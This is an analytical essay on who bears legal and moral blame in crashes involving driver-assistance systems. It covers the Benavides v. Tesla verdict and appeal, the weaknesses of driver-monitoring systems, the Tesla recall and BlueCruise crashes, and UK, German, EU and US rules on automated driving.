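Tesla has a stronger argument that a restriction might not have prevented the crash. The plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee could have reached for his phone in an ordinary car, and other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor who testified for the plaintiffs, believed he reached down because he thought the car would cover for him, but she conceded that she couldn't know whether he would have behaved differently without Autopilot. Still, a driver who has to steer has an extra reason to look up, particularly at 62 mph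 on a dark road, so the jury could reasonably have thought Autopilot made the crash more likely.

McGee's earlier trips count against both him and Tesla. In three months, Tesla's system had shut off Autopilot 23 times because he wasn't paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using it. These shutoffs frequently reminded him that he had to watch the road. Tesla had recorded the misuse without doing much to restrict it. Tesla says its engineers had considered that drivers might stop paying attention or use Autopilot on unsuitable roads. The company offers this as evidence of care, but it also shows that Tesla could foresee what McGee did.

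Tesla also counts one audible and four visual warnings in the 75 seconds before the crash. According to the court's order, a visual alert 66 seconds before impact warned McGee that the cruise control would not brake, and he received no others while pressing the accelerator except one when Autopilot shut off. If both accounts are right, most of the warnings came when the car was about a mile from the intersection. They reminded McGee of his general duty to watch but did not alert him to the stop sign or the Tahoe.

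### How the jury's award adds up

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $59 million for Benavides Leon's death and $70 million for Angulo's injuries. This was $20 million more than their lawyers had asked for. Tesla has to pay only its 33 percent share, or $42.57 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone, bringing Tesla's total to about $242.6 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer before the trial, according to Electrek (2026).

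The judgment doesn't order anyone to pay the other $86.4 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant, so the 67 percent of fault assigned to him only reduced what Tesla owed. Each percentage point assigned to him saved Tesla $1.29 million.

The division of fault also has little effect on how much Tesla will pay overall, because more than four-fifths of its bill is punitive damages, which the jury did not reduce for McGee's share. The jury put two-thirds of the fault on McGee, the driver, though the headline figure of $243 million could give the impression that it mostly blamed Tesla.

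### If the driver had been the one suing

The case is unusual because Angulo and Benavides Leon had no fault of their own that could affect the award. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most fatal Autopilot crashes have killed the Tesla's driver. When a driver or the driver's family sues, the result depends heavily on the state's comparative fault rule, which adjusts damages for the plaintiff's share of the fault.

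Under pure comparative fault, courts reduce a plaintiff's damages only by the plaintiff's own percentage of fault. Most states award nothing to a plaintiff who was mostly at fault, with the cutoff at 50 percent in some states and just above it in others. Florida used the pure rule at the time of the crash, but in 2023 it barred mostly at-fault plaintiffs from recovering damages in most negligence cases.

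Suppose McGee had suffered Angulo's injuries and a jury had valued them at the same $70 million. The table shows how much he could recover from Tesla at different shares of fault, under a rule that he recovers nothing if he is more than 50 percent at fault.

| Driver's share of the fault | Pure comparative fault | Barred above 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | $42.0 million | $42.0 million |
| 50% | $35.0 million | $35.0 million |
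| 51% | $34.3 million | Nothing |
| 67% | $23.1 million | Nothing |

With the jury's actual split, McGee would get nothing under the bar and $23.1 million under the pure rule, the same amount Angulo was awarded from Tesla.

The bar is reasonable in one respect, since it seems odd for someone who caused most of their own injury to collect millions from a party that was less at fault. But a jury can't measure fault to within one percentage point, and in this example the step from 50 to 51 percent costs the driver $35 million.

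The bar also makes Tesla's liability depend on who gets hurt. The car would have had the same weaknesses whether the crash injured McGee or a stranger. If drivers are usually the victims and juries usually find them mostly at fault, a manufacturer in a state with a bar will rarely pay for a design that contributes a third of the fault. This gives it less financial reason to make the car safer for careless drivers, even though a safer design would also protect the people around them.

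Tesla has also avoided liability without relying on the bar. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* reports that in the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury decided Tesla bore no blame.

### The punitive damages and the appeal

On February 20, 2026, Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict. She said the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, Georgia and Alabama.

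The punitive damages look like the most vulnerable part of the judgment. Florida allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, at a level comparable to criminal manslaughter. In a February opinion for a Florida appeals court, Kuntz (2025) held that the estate of another driver, Jeremy Banner, had not shown the level of negligence needed to seek punitive damages from Tesla. Tesla says the evidence in the two cases was essentially the same. A federal court applying Florida law has to take such a decision seriously.

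The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports Tesla, adds that the plaintiffs tried the case entirely on strict liability and that the jury made no specific findings about Tesla's moral culpability. This is a good objection to reading the 33 percent as a measure of blame. It is a weaker objection to reading the punitive award that way, because the award implies that the jury thought Tesla had done something seriously wrong, though the verdict doesn't show what.

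The jury may have been punishing Tesla for its conduct after the crash. The plaintiffs' lawyers told jurors that Tesla had tried to hide data from the car. Bloom ruled that the alleged concealment had no bearing on punitive damages, but according to Tesla, only after the jury had heard a great deal about it. In a Bloomberg podcast that Tesla attached to its motion, Cummings said she thought the jury had understood the punitive damages to be "due to Tesla's cover up of a lot of the data."

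Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in October 2025 Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations, after a researcher recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. This was serious litigation misconduct, but it can't have contributed to the crash.

The Washington Legal Foundation also argues that punitive damages are inappropriate when someone else is mainly responsible. This is unconvincing as a claim about blame, because a company could know that its product would kill people and still be less at fault for a particular crash than a driver who behaved terribly.

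On July 9, 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the court to rule for Tesla or order a new trial. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to cancel the punitive damages or limit them to three times the net compensatory damages. Tesla had asked Bloom for the same limit, and had argued that the US Constitution requires an even lower limit, equal to the compensatory damages.

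| Possible result on appeal | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment upheld | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Punitive damages capped at three times compensatory | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
| Punitive damages equal to compensatory | $42.6 million | $85.1 million |
| No punitive damages | $0 | $42.6 million |
| Judgment for Tesla | $0 | $0 |

Florida's statute limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, but the parties dispute whether to multiply Tesla's share or the full $129 million. The limit would be $127.7 million using Tesla's share and $387 million using the full amount. The jury's punitive award is well within the higher limit. Tesla argues for the lower one because a company only 1 percent responsible for a $300,000 loss could otherwise owe $900,000 in punitive damages on top of $3,000 in compensation.

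Tesla's reading also has an odd consequence, because it lowers the cap on punitive damages as the driver's share of the fault rises. If the jury had put 90 percent of the fault on McGee, the cap would have fallen to $38.7 million, even if Tesla had acted the same way.

Tesla's supporters also warn that the verdict will discourage innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the jury punished Tesla for offering one safety technology without adding several more, so manufacturers may decide to offer none. This is a real risk for features that only back up the driver, such as emergency braking. The argument is less persuasive for a system that takes over steering and leaves the driver to watch, since that system creates the watching task. Requiring the manufacturer to restrict where people use it might slow its spread but could also prevent some harm.

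The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), last updated July 9, lists the appeal as pending, and the court appears not to have decided it by early December.

Florida's legislature could change the rules for later cases regardless of what the court decides. Senate Bill 1616, filed by Senator Tom Leek, would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in the Judiciary Committee on March 13, 2026, but Leek or another senator could file it again. Electrek reports that Leek is tentatively in line to become Senate president after the 2030 elections.

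### Settlements, another override and a criminal conviction

Tesla has settled other cases before a jury could divide the fault. One concerned Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez, who died in California in February 2023 when his Model S, with Autopilot on, hit a fire truck parked across a freeway. His brother was seriously injured. The parties reached a confidential settlement in federal court, according to IT之家's September Chinese news report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). According to the same report, Tesla settled another suit in June over a pedestrian's death involving its Full Self-Driving feature.

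The Mendoza case had already produced a ruling on the name "Autopilot". In May 2025, according to IT之家, Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the claim that Tesla had concealed information but let a claim of fraudulent misrepresentation continue. He considered the name misleading and said Musk's public statements could support a claim. The case never reached a jury, so nobody decided whether the name had misled Mendoza.

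If the name "Autopilot" would lead a reasonable buyer to think that the car can drive itself, a driver who trusts it is less to blame. But most people don't seem to understand the name that way. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 percent, thought the car could drive itself. That is still a lot of people if a manufacturer sells millions of cars, and others may have a vaguer belief, like McGee's, that the car will prevent most crashes. The name is a weak excuse for a driver who testifies, as McGee did, that he knew he had to watch.

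The report credits Chhabria's ruling with pushing Tesla to settle. The ruling may have helped, but Tesla settled more than a year later, after the Benavides verdict had shown what a jury might do. The terms are confidential, so the settlement doesn't show how the two sides would have divided the fault.

In some crashes the driver's actions seem to make it harder to blame the system. In 2026 a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old grandmother. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot. McGee, by contrast, never pressed the pedal more than 20 percent of the way, and his car continued to steer.

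The override in Texas is good evidence that the driver's foot caused the crash, but it doesn't show how much the driver was to blame, because the pedal reading is the same whether a driver floors the accelerator on purpose, mistakes it for the brake, or has a sudden seizure. A driver who does it on purpose deserves far more blame than one who confuses the pedals, and one who has a seizure may deserve none.

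Criminal courts don't divide fault by percentage, though a defective design can affect whether a court finds a driver grossly negligent or lead a judge to be lenient. In December 2019, a Model S on Autopilot left a freeway in Gardena, California, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. The driver pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter and received probation in 2023. As in the Uber case, only the person behind the wheel faced criminal punishment.

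Prosecuting the driver is fair up to a point, because a manufacturer's fault doesn't cancel the driver's. It becomes unfair if prosecutors look closely only at the driver. A driver who ran a red light is easy to identify, but a manufacturer's decisions are spread over years and many employees, which makes it hard to prove that any one person had a guilty state of mind.

### What the percentages say about blame

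The Benavides percentages are evidence that a group of ordinary people, after hearing both sides, rejected both the claim that only the driver was at fault and the idea that relying on Autopilot excused him. But the jury gave no reasons. It may have thought that Tesla should have restricted Autopilot to highways, monitored McGee better, or explained the risks more clearly, and different jurors may have had different reasons.

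The two percentages also have different bases, since McGee's share reflects careless driving and Tesla's reflects a defective product. Under strict liability, a product can be defective even if the company was careful. One of Florida's tests counts a car as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, regardless of what Tesla's engineers knew. A jury could therefore assign a company 33 percent of the fault without thinking it deserved moral criticism. This jury evidently thought Tesla did deserve it, but only the punitive damages show that.

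The shares also don't measure how bad anyone's conduct was, because they always add up to 100 percent. If McGee had also been drunk, his share would probably have risen and Tesla's would have fallen, even though Tesla's conduct would have been the same. Two parties could split the fault equally whether both made small mistakes or both were reckless.

McGee's control and knowledge are a better guide to his blame than the jury's 67 percent. For about 11 seconds, he could have seen the intersection by glancing at the road. He also knew that the car would not stop at the sign, and he had chosen to speed. A driver who did the same in an ordinary car would deserve heavy blame, and Autopilot reduces McGee's only a little. Tesla also deserves substantial blame because it had years to act on a foreseeable kind of misuse and let the car steer on a road that its own manual ruled out.

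## Cameras that check whether the driver is still watching

The 23 Autopilot shutoffs before George McGee's crash were a kind of driver monitoring, which uses sensors to check whether the driver is attentive. Monitoring is the main way a manufacturer can help the driver of a partly automated car keep watching the road, and it also records how well the driver did so.

### Torque sensors

The older method measures torque, the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, explains how this worked in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. If the sensor detected no force for a short time, a grey icon, a flashing blue light and a written message prompted the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, more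 urgent visual and audible alarms followed. As a last resort, the car slowed to a stop and blocked Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

A torque sensor can't detect whether the driver is looking at the road. Someone reading a text message could pass Tesla's check by nudging the wheel, tapping the turn-signal stalk or turning a dial. On some systems, a weight hung on the wheel can register as the driver's hands. On the trip that ended in the 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, the first fatal crash with partial automation that the NTSB investigated, the sensor detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds in the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on.

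The sensor can also warn a driver who is holding the wheel but not moving it enough. In the IIHS study, about half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. A lawyer who tells a jury how many warnings a driver received may therefore be including many that came while the driver was following the manual.

### Gaze cameras

The newer method uses a camera that faces the driver. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the camera in the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, whose partial automation system, BlueCruise, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. The camera sits on the steering column and estimates from the driver's eyes and head which part of the car they are looking at. Drivers count as attentive only if they appear to be looking at the windshield.

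| Driver's behaviour | Car's response |
|---|---|
| Looks away for 5 seconds | Shows a warning and sounds a chime, or only shows the warning if the driver is looking at the instrument panel |
| Keeps looking at the instrument panel for 3 more seconds | Adds the chime |
| Still doesn't look up | Adds a continuous sound and a vibration |
| Never looks up | Brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it can't see the lane lines |

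The last step is also risky, because a car moving at 6 mph on a motorway endangers everyone behind it, including drivers who are relying on their own partial automation. Slowing down is probably still better than continuing at 70 mph with a driver who doesn't respond.

The weak point in Ford's design was the timer, which reset whenever the camera detected the driver looking ahead for 0.2 seconds. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without a warning. Their eyes would be off the road 96 percent of the time, and at 70 mph the car would travel about 500 feet each time they looked away.

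A camera also can't see what the driver is thinking about. Someone whose mind has wandered may still be facing the windshield, and Ford's camera wasn't designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. So camera monitoring is much better at catching a driver who looks at a phone than one who gradually stops noticing the road, the problem Mackworth studied.

### What drivers learn from the reminders

IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AgeLab lent the 2020 Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation and recorded them for a month. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) reports the full study. The volunteers drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. On average they responded within about three seconds, usually by nudging the wheel. Only 72 warnings escalated, and 16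 of those ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

The drivers seem to have learned how to stop the reminders more than how to watch the road. Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders became 26 percent more frequent per 1,000 miles, while escalations fell by 64 percent as drivers responded faster. But in the ten seconds before and after the reminders, they looked away more, did more unrelated things and had both hands off the wheel more often than before. They also let go of the wheel again sooner after a reminder stopped.

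The study included only fourteen drivers, too few to show how common this behaviour is, and it measured attention only around warnings. It also can't show whether the drivers became more likely to crash. IIHS notes that long lapses are more dangerous than short ones, so frequent reminders might help even if drivers respond to them half-heartedly.

In a second study, 29 volunteers spent four weeks driving a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that required hands on the wheel. The researchers split the volunteers into three groups because Volvo updated the software during the study. On highways, all three groups ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with Pilot Assist on than with it off. Some of that difference may come from drivers choosing to use Pilot Assist on easy stretches, where they would have been more distracted anyway. Two groups became more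 distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30 percent of the time from the start, even though it had the updated reminders.

### How IIHS rates the safeguards

In March 2024, IIHS published its first ratings of the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems. To earn a good rating, a system must monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, and stop the car if the driver ignores the warnings. It also must not run when the driver has turned off automatic emergency braking. IIHS rated none of the 14 good. Lexus's Teammate was acceptable, systems from General Motors and Nissan were marginal, and the other 11 were poor, including both of Tesla's.

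Only Ford's two systems were rated acceptable for driver monitoring, and none was rated higher. Ford's reminders were also rated good. BlueCruise was still rated poor overall, partly because drivers could use it with emergency braking turned off. The ratings measure design features, not crashes, so they can't show how much safer a good system would be. But two drivers using BlueCruise hit stopped cars in early 2024, even though IIHS considered its driver monitoring some of the best on the market.

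### The Tesla recall

*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes NHTSA's investigation of Autopilot, which covered many more crashes. The agency reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot had reportedly been on. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in those 211 crashes.

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

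| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 crashes, more than half, the driver had at least five seconds to react. In a group of 135 crashes, 82 percent of the drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet NHTSA found that drivers crashed despite meeting Tesla's own criteria for being engaged, so a driver could meet those criteria without watching the road. The figures don't show how often Autopilot users were inattentive, because they leave out every driver who looked up in time.

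NHTSA also criticised Autopilot for resisting drivers who tried to steer and switching off its steering if they persisted, which could discourage them from taking part in the driving. It objected to the name too, because "Autopilot" suggested that the driver was not in control, while competitors used words such as "assist".

Tesla recalled about two million cars on December 12, 2023, conceding that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. A software update enlarged warnings on some models, tightened monitoring just after a driver turned Autopilot on and when the car approached traffic lights or stop signs off the highway, and introduced a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings. The suspension came after three or five forced shutoffs, depending on whether the car had a working cabin camera. If all of McGee's 23 shutoffs had counted, this rule would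 have suspended him several times before his crash.

NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 cars, or 98.8 percent, had received the update. It is much less clear whether the update worked. NHTSA opened a review of it in 2024, and its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of updated cars, nine of them frontal. When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The remedy also included a simpler way to turn Autopilot on, meant to reduce confusion about whether it was steering, but this was optional and off by default in cars already on the road.

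Twenty crashes among some two million cars are hard to interpret unless we know how far those cars had driven on Autopilot. NHTSA asked Tesla for that mileage week by week, for cars with and without the update. Those figures would allow a fairly good comparison, because the update didn't reach every car at the same time.

### Two BlueCruise crashes

On February 24, 2024, a Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The Honda's driver died. The Mach-E was going about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone, and neither the car nor its driver braked.

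In the last five seconds, the Ford driver spent a total of four seconds looking at the car's central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station. He looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance reset the timer, so the car gave no warning during those five seconds and the monitoring system recorded him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB concluded that the glances were too short for him to recognise the Honda as a hazard.

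He had received two earlier warnings for looking away, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimates he was looking away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although most of the look that set off the first warning must have come before then. The warnings make it hard for him to claim he didn't know he should be watching. But he was using a screen Ford had built into the car, on a road Ford had approved for hands-free driving.

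The San Antonio driver also had reason to expect more help than he got. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control is designed not to slow for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving, because Ford worried about sudden braking for signs and bridges. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a crash-avoidance system but doesn't mention this limit. A driver who knew that the car wouldn't slow for a stopped vehicle at motorway speed would have a much stronger reason to look up. This shifts some of the blame to Ford, though it doesn't excuse the driver, who had clear instructions to watch the road.

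Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stopped cars in a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. The Ford driver was impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have made the impairment worse. She was going 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the car had warned her about looking away. For the last five seconds, the camera recorded her as looking through the windshield, but a photograph from inside the car showed her holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel.

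NTSB investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and had him look at a phone held above the wheel. The system consistently recorded him as looking at the road. The NTSB concluded that the driver in Philadelphia could have used her phone this way without getting a warning. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday.

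The Philadelphia driver deserves far more blame than the one in San Antonio, because she chose to drive drunk and much too fast. Better monitoring might still have saved two lives. Ford could also have limited the damage by not letting BlueCruise run at 27 mph over the limit. The NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes, as it had with Uber. It listed the excessive speed that Ford's system permitted as a contributing factor in Philadelphia, but didn't list weak driver monitoring as one in either crash.

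### European and American rules

The European Union has required systems that warn distracted drivers in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The systems must work in both manual driving and partial automation. Euro NCAP, the ratings organisation, sets more detailed criteria that aren't law but that cars must meet to get a top rating. The table compares the 2022 Ford with the October 2025 version of the criteria, as the NTSB summarises it.

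| | 2022 Ford BlueCruise | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Longest single look away before a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Warning once they total 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look ahead needed to reset the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

The criteria would close the gap that let drivers look away 96 percent of the time. But they might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver's glances away may have reached ten seconds only shortly before impact, and he had already gone back to the screen after two warnings. The phone rule would have been more likely to help in Philadelphia, provided the driver was sober enough to respond.

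The United States has no equivalent requirement. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA to work with SAE International to develop standards for driver monitoring, and then to make them compulsory. SAE showed little interest, and NHTSA was still doing research in November 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB replaced that request with a more specific one, asking NHTSA to require systems that add up short glances away from the road, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and warn drivers quickly enough to keep those glances short. It also asked Ford to make the same changes in its new cars.

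Congress has been considering H.R. 7389, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, which deals with what drivers understand about these systems. The bill was still a proposal in the House when a substitute text appeared on May 19, 2026. That text, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026), defines partial automation as a system that does part of the driving "with the expectation that the driver monitors the system". This would make the driver's task of watching part of the product's legal definition.

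The substitute text addresses advertising and sales in a section on consumer information about partly automated vehicles and another called "Know before you drive". Both are meant to help buyers understand what the systems can and cannot do. NHTSA would also set up a working group to recommend how to teach the public the difference between partial automation and systems that do all the driving. The group would consider consistent names for features and changes to the window sticker on new cars, and would have three years to report.

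Clearer information could correct some misunderstandings. In *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems*, Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) found that 53 percent of surveyed General Motors Super Cruise users, 42 percent of Autopilot users and 12 percent of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. The systems' names can't fully explain these differences, since "Super Cruise" suggests less automation than "Autopilot". Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, which may do more than any advertisement to convince them that the car can drive itself. The three brands also attract different buyers.

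The NTSB found that both drivers in the BlueCruise crashes were familiar with the system, and concluded that more information wouldn't have prevented the crashes. That seems right about their general duty to watch the road, but less obviously so about the 65 mph limit, which the manual didn't explain.

### Does monitoring make the duty fair?

Defenders of driver monitoring can argue that it makes the task of watching achievable. People can't stay alert for hours by willpower, but they can respond to a warning after three seconds. Alexandra Mueller, who led the Tesla study, told IIHS that escalating reminders are "very effective" at changing what drivers do. On this view, a driver who ignores timely warnings had enough control and knowledge to deserve blame.

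A critic can reply that monitoring leaves drivers with a task they do badly and then produces evidence against them when they fail. NTSB also cites research showing that drivers sometimes see a hazard and still don't act because they expect the car to respond, a problem gaze cameras can't fix. Drivers may also gain little safety by taking on this task. An IIHS study found that Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars with only features such as collision warning and emergency braking. Drivers may accept the risk for convenience, but the people in a stopped car ahead have not agreed to it.

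Both sides are partly right, because they have different drivers in mind. Good monitoring makes it harder to use a phone or watch a film, and a driver who deliberately defeats it deserves more blame than one whose car gave no warning. It helps much less when a driver is facing the road and trying to pay attention. If such a driver fails to notice a stopped truck, a recording showing their eyes on the road should count in their favour.

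An experiment could show how many drivers are in that second position. Researchers could have people drive on a test track for an hour or two and then encounter a realistic dummy car stopped in their lane. Some would drive manually, some with partial automation and weak monitoring, and some with partial automation and monitoring that meets Euro NCAP's criteria. If the closely monitored drivers avoided the dummy about as often as the manual drivers did, the duty to watch would look achievable. If many of them hit it while looking at the road, better cameras wouldn't make the duty fair, and the manufacturer would need to change the driver's task.

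Letting drivers steer along with the system may keep them engaged by giving them something to do. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, owners of cars that allow this were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in risky situations. That is only what owners said they would do, and shared steering doesn't suit a system sold as hands-free.

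The complaint about evidence needs a different test, based on what companies do with the data before anyone gets hurt. A manufacturer that suspends drivers after repeated warnings is using monitoring to prevent crashes, while one that records the warnings and brings them up only in court is mainly protecting itself. McGee's 23 shutoffs look more like self-protection, though the suspensions Tesla introduced in 2023 are a step towards prevention.

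Access to the data also matters. After the BlueCruise crashes, investigators needed Ford's help even to establish that the system had been on, and in San Antonio the module that should have recorded what the car's sensors detected had saved nothing. US rules don't require manufacturers to record how partial automation was operating before a crash, whereas EU rules require new cars to record the state of their safety systems for the 30 seconds beforehand. Without a requirement like the EU's, a driver accused of not watching may be unable to show what the car was doing at the time.

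## Laws that decide who answers while the car drives itself

George McGee and the two BlueCruise drivers had a duty to watch the road, however well their cars seemed to be driving. For cars that can drive without a person watching, legislators can remove that duty and make a company responsible for the driving instead. They then have to decide when responsibility passes from the user to the company and how it passes back.

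The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets out in detail who is responsible while a car drives itself. Germany has allowed drivers of some automated cars to look away since 2017, and a United Nations regulation sets a minimum time for handing control back. In the United States, two academics have drafted a law that states could adopt.

### What the UK government authorises

Under the Act, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it passes a self-driving test. The vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally while its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. Partial automation fails this test because it depends on a driver keeping watch.

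A car may pass the test on motorways but fail it in towns, so each authorisation must specify where a self-driving feature may operate, how the user turns it on and off, and whether it needs a person on board who could take control. If no such person is needed, as in a robotaxi, the government can license an operator to detect and deal with problems during the journey.

Every authorised vehicle must also have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle keeps passing the test. The entity must be reputable, competent and financially sound, and it is listed in a public register. This partly answers Elish's worry about scattered control, because organisations can less easily blame one another when one of them is legally responsible, though that company may still avoid punishment.

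The government must judge safety by a published statement of principles, which must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than that of the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But it applies to a vehicle's overall safety, so a car could meet it and still occasionally make a mistake that no careful driver would make. It is also unclear what the public would accept as careful and competent. The Department for Transport commissioned research on this, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

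### The user-in-charge

The user-in-charge is a person who is in position to control the car while an authorised feature drives it. Under the Act, this person commits no offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", so prosecutors can't charge them if the car speeds or runs a red light. The immunity covers crimes and penalty charges but not compensation. Under a separate 2018 statute, the car's insurer compensates people harmed when the car causes a crash while driving itself.

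The user still counts as the driver in other respects. The immunity doesn't cover a driver's condition or qualifications, so the user must be sober and licensed. It also doesn't cover unpaid tolls or leaving the car parked illegally. Users lose the immunity if they tamper with the equipment to make the feature work where it isn't authorised. Turning the feature on when the car is in an obviously dangerous state is a new offence, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment if someone dies as a result.

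Someone who climbs into the back seat while the car is driving itself stops being the user-in-charge but keeps a driver's legal duties until another person takes over or the feature is off. Leaving nobody in position to control the car is an offence, unless the car has a feature authorised to work that way and a licensed operator oversees the trip.

Duties such as checking the tyres, staying sober and remaining in the driver's seat are fairly easy to justify, because users can meet them without staying alert for a rare event.

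### How responsibility returns to the user

The user's main remaining task is to respond to a transition demand, the UK's term for a takeover request. The demand starts a transition period, by the end of which the user has to take control. If a car can issue these demands, the Act tells the government to set requirements that, as far as reasonably practicable, achieve five things:

- Anyone who might legally be the user, including a disabled person, can perceive the demand.
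- The period is long enough for the user to prepare and take control.
- The car keeps driving itself safely and legally throughout the period.
- The car gives another signal when the period ends.
- The car deals safely with a user who hasn't taken over.

The user's immunity ends when the period does, even if they still haven't touched the controls. However, if the car then breaches the requirement to deal safely with an unresponsive user, the user remains immune for what results. A user who ignores the demand could therefore be prosecuted if the car stops as designed in a place where stopping is an offence, but not if it drives into a queue instead of stopping.

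The immunity can also cover a crash that happens just after the user takes control. Suppose the car steers towards a barrier, and the user grabs the wheel one second before impact but can't prevent the crash. The immunity still applies if the crash results from what the car did earlier and the user, once in control, drove as well as a careful and competent driver could be expected to "in the circumstances". Those circumstances include having only one second to act.

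Users who rely on the immunity have to prove that they were in charge of a self-driving car and that the transition period hadn't ended. They will usually need the car's records to do so. If the records are missing or inaccurate, an innocent user could be convicted. But a user who says the car failed to stop safely after the period ended only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

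### Progress by late 2026

The Act became law on May 20, 2024, but it doesn't protect any users yet. The government can't authorise a vehicle until the statement of safety principles takes effect, which requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament. The government published ten draft principles on June 17, 2026, and took comments until September 9. The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

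ITS UK, a transport technology association, supports the draft principles as a strong and sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026). The principles include anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and behaving predictably. They don't cover the handover to the user, which the government's consultation document, *Automated Vehicles*, leaves to the wider regulatory framework. So Britain has decided that the transition period must be long enough but has not specified its length.

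### Germany's duty to stay ready

Germany's Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*) treats the person who turns on an automated driving function as the driver, even while the car steers itself. The driver may turn away from the traffic and the controls but must stay alert enough to take over at any time. They must take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when they notice, or should notice from obvious circumstances, that the conditions for using the system no longer hold, for example because a car with a motorway-only system has left the motorway.

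A British user-in-charge has no comparable duty to act before a transition demand. The German duty is somewhat awkward because a driver who is legally reading may miss circumstances that would be obvious to someone watching the road. A fair court would probably ask what was obvious to a person who had looked away, such as a violent shudder or a loud bang.

*Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), the German government's evaluation of its automated driving rules, explains that "without delay" means the driver must respond without culpable hesitation. Courts decide case by case whether a driver did so. They can consider the hazard and what the driver was doing, but nobody can know in advance how many seconds are allowed.

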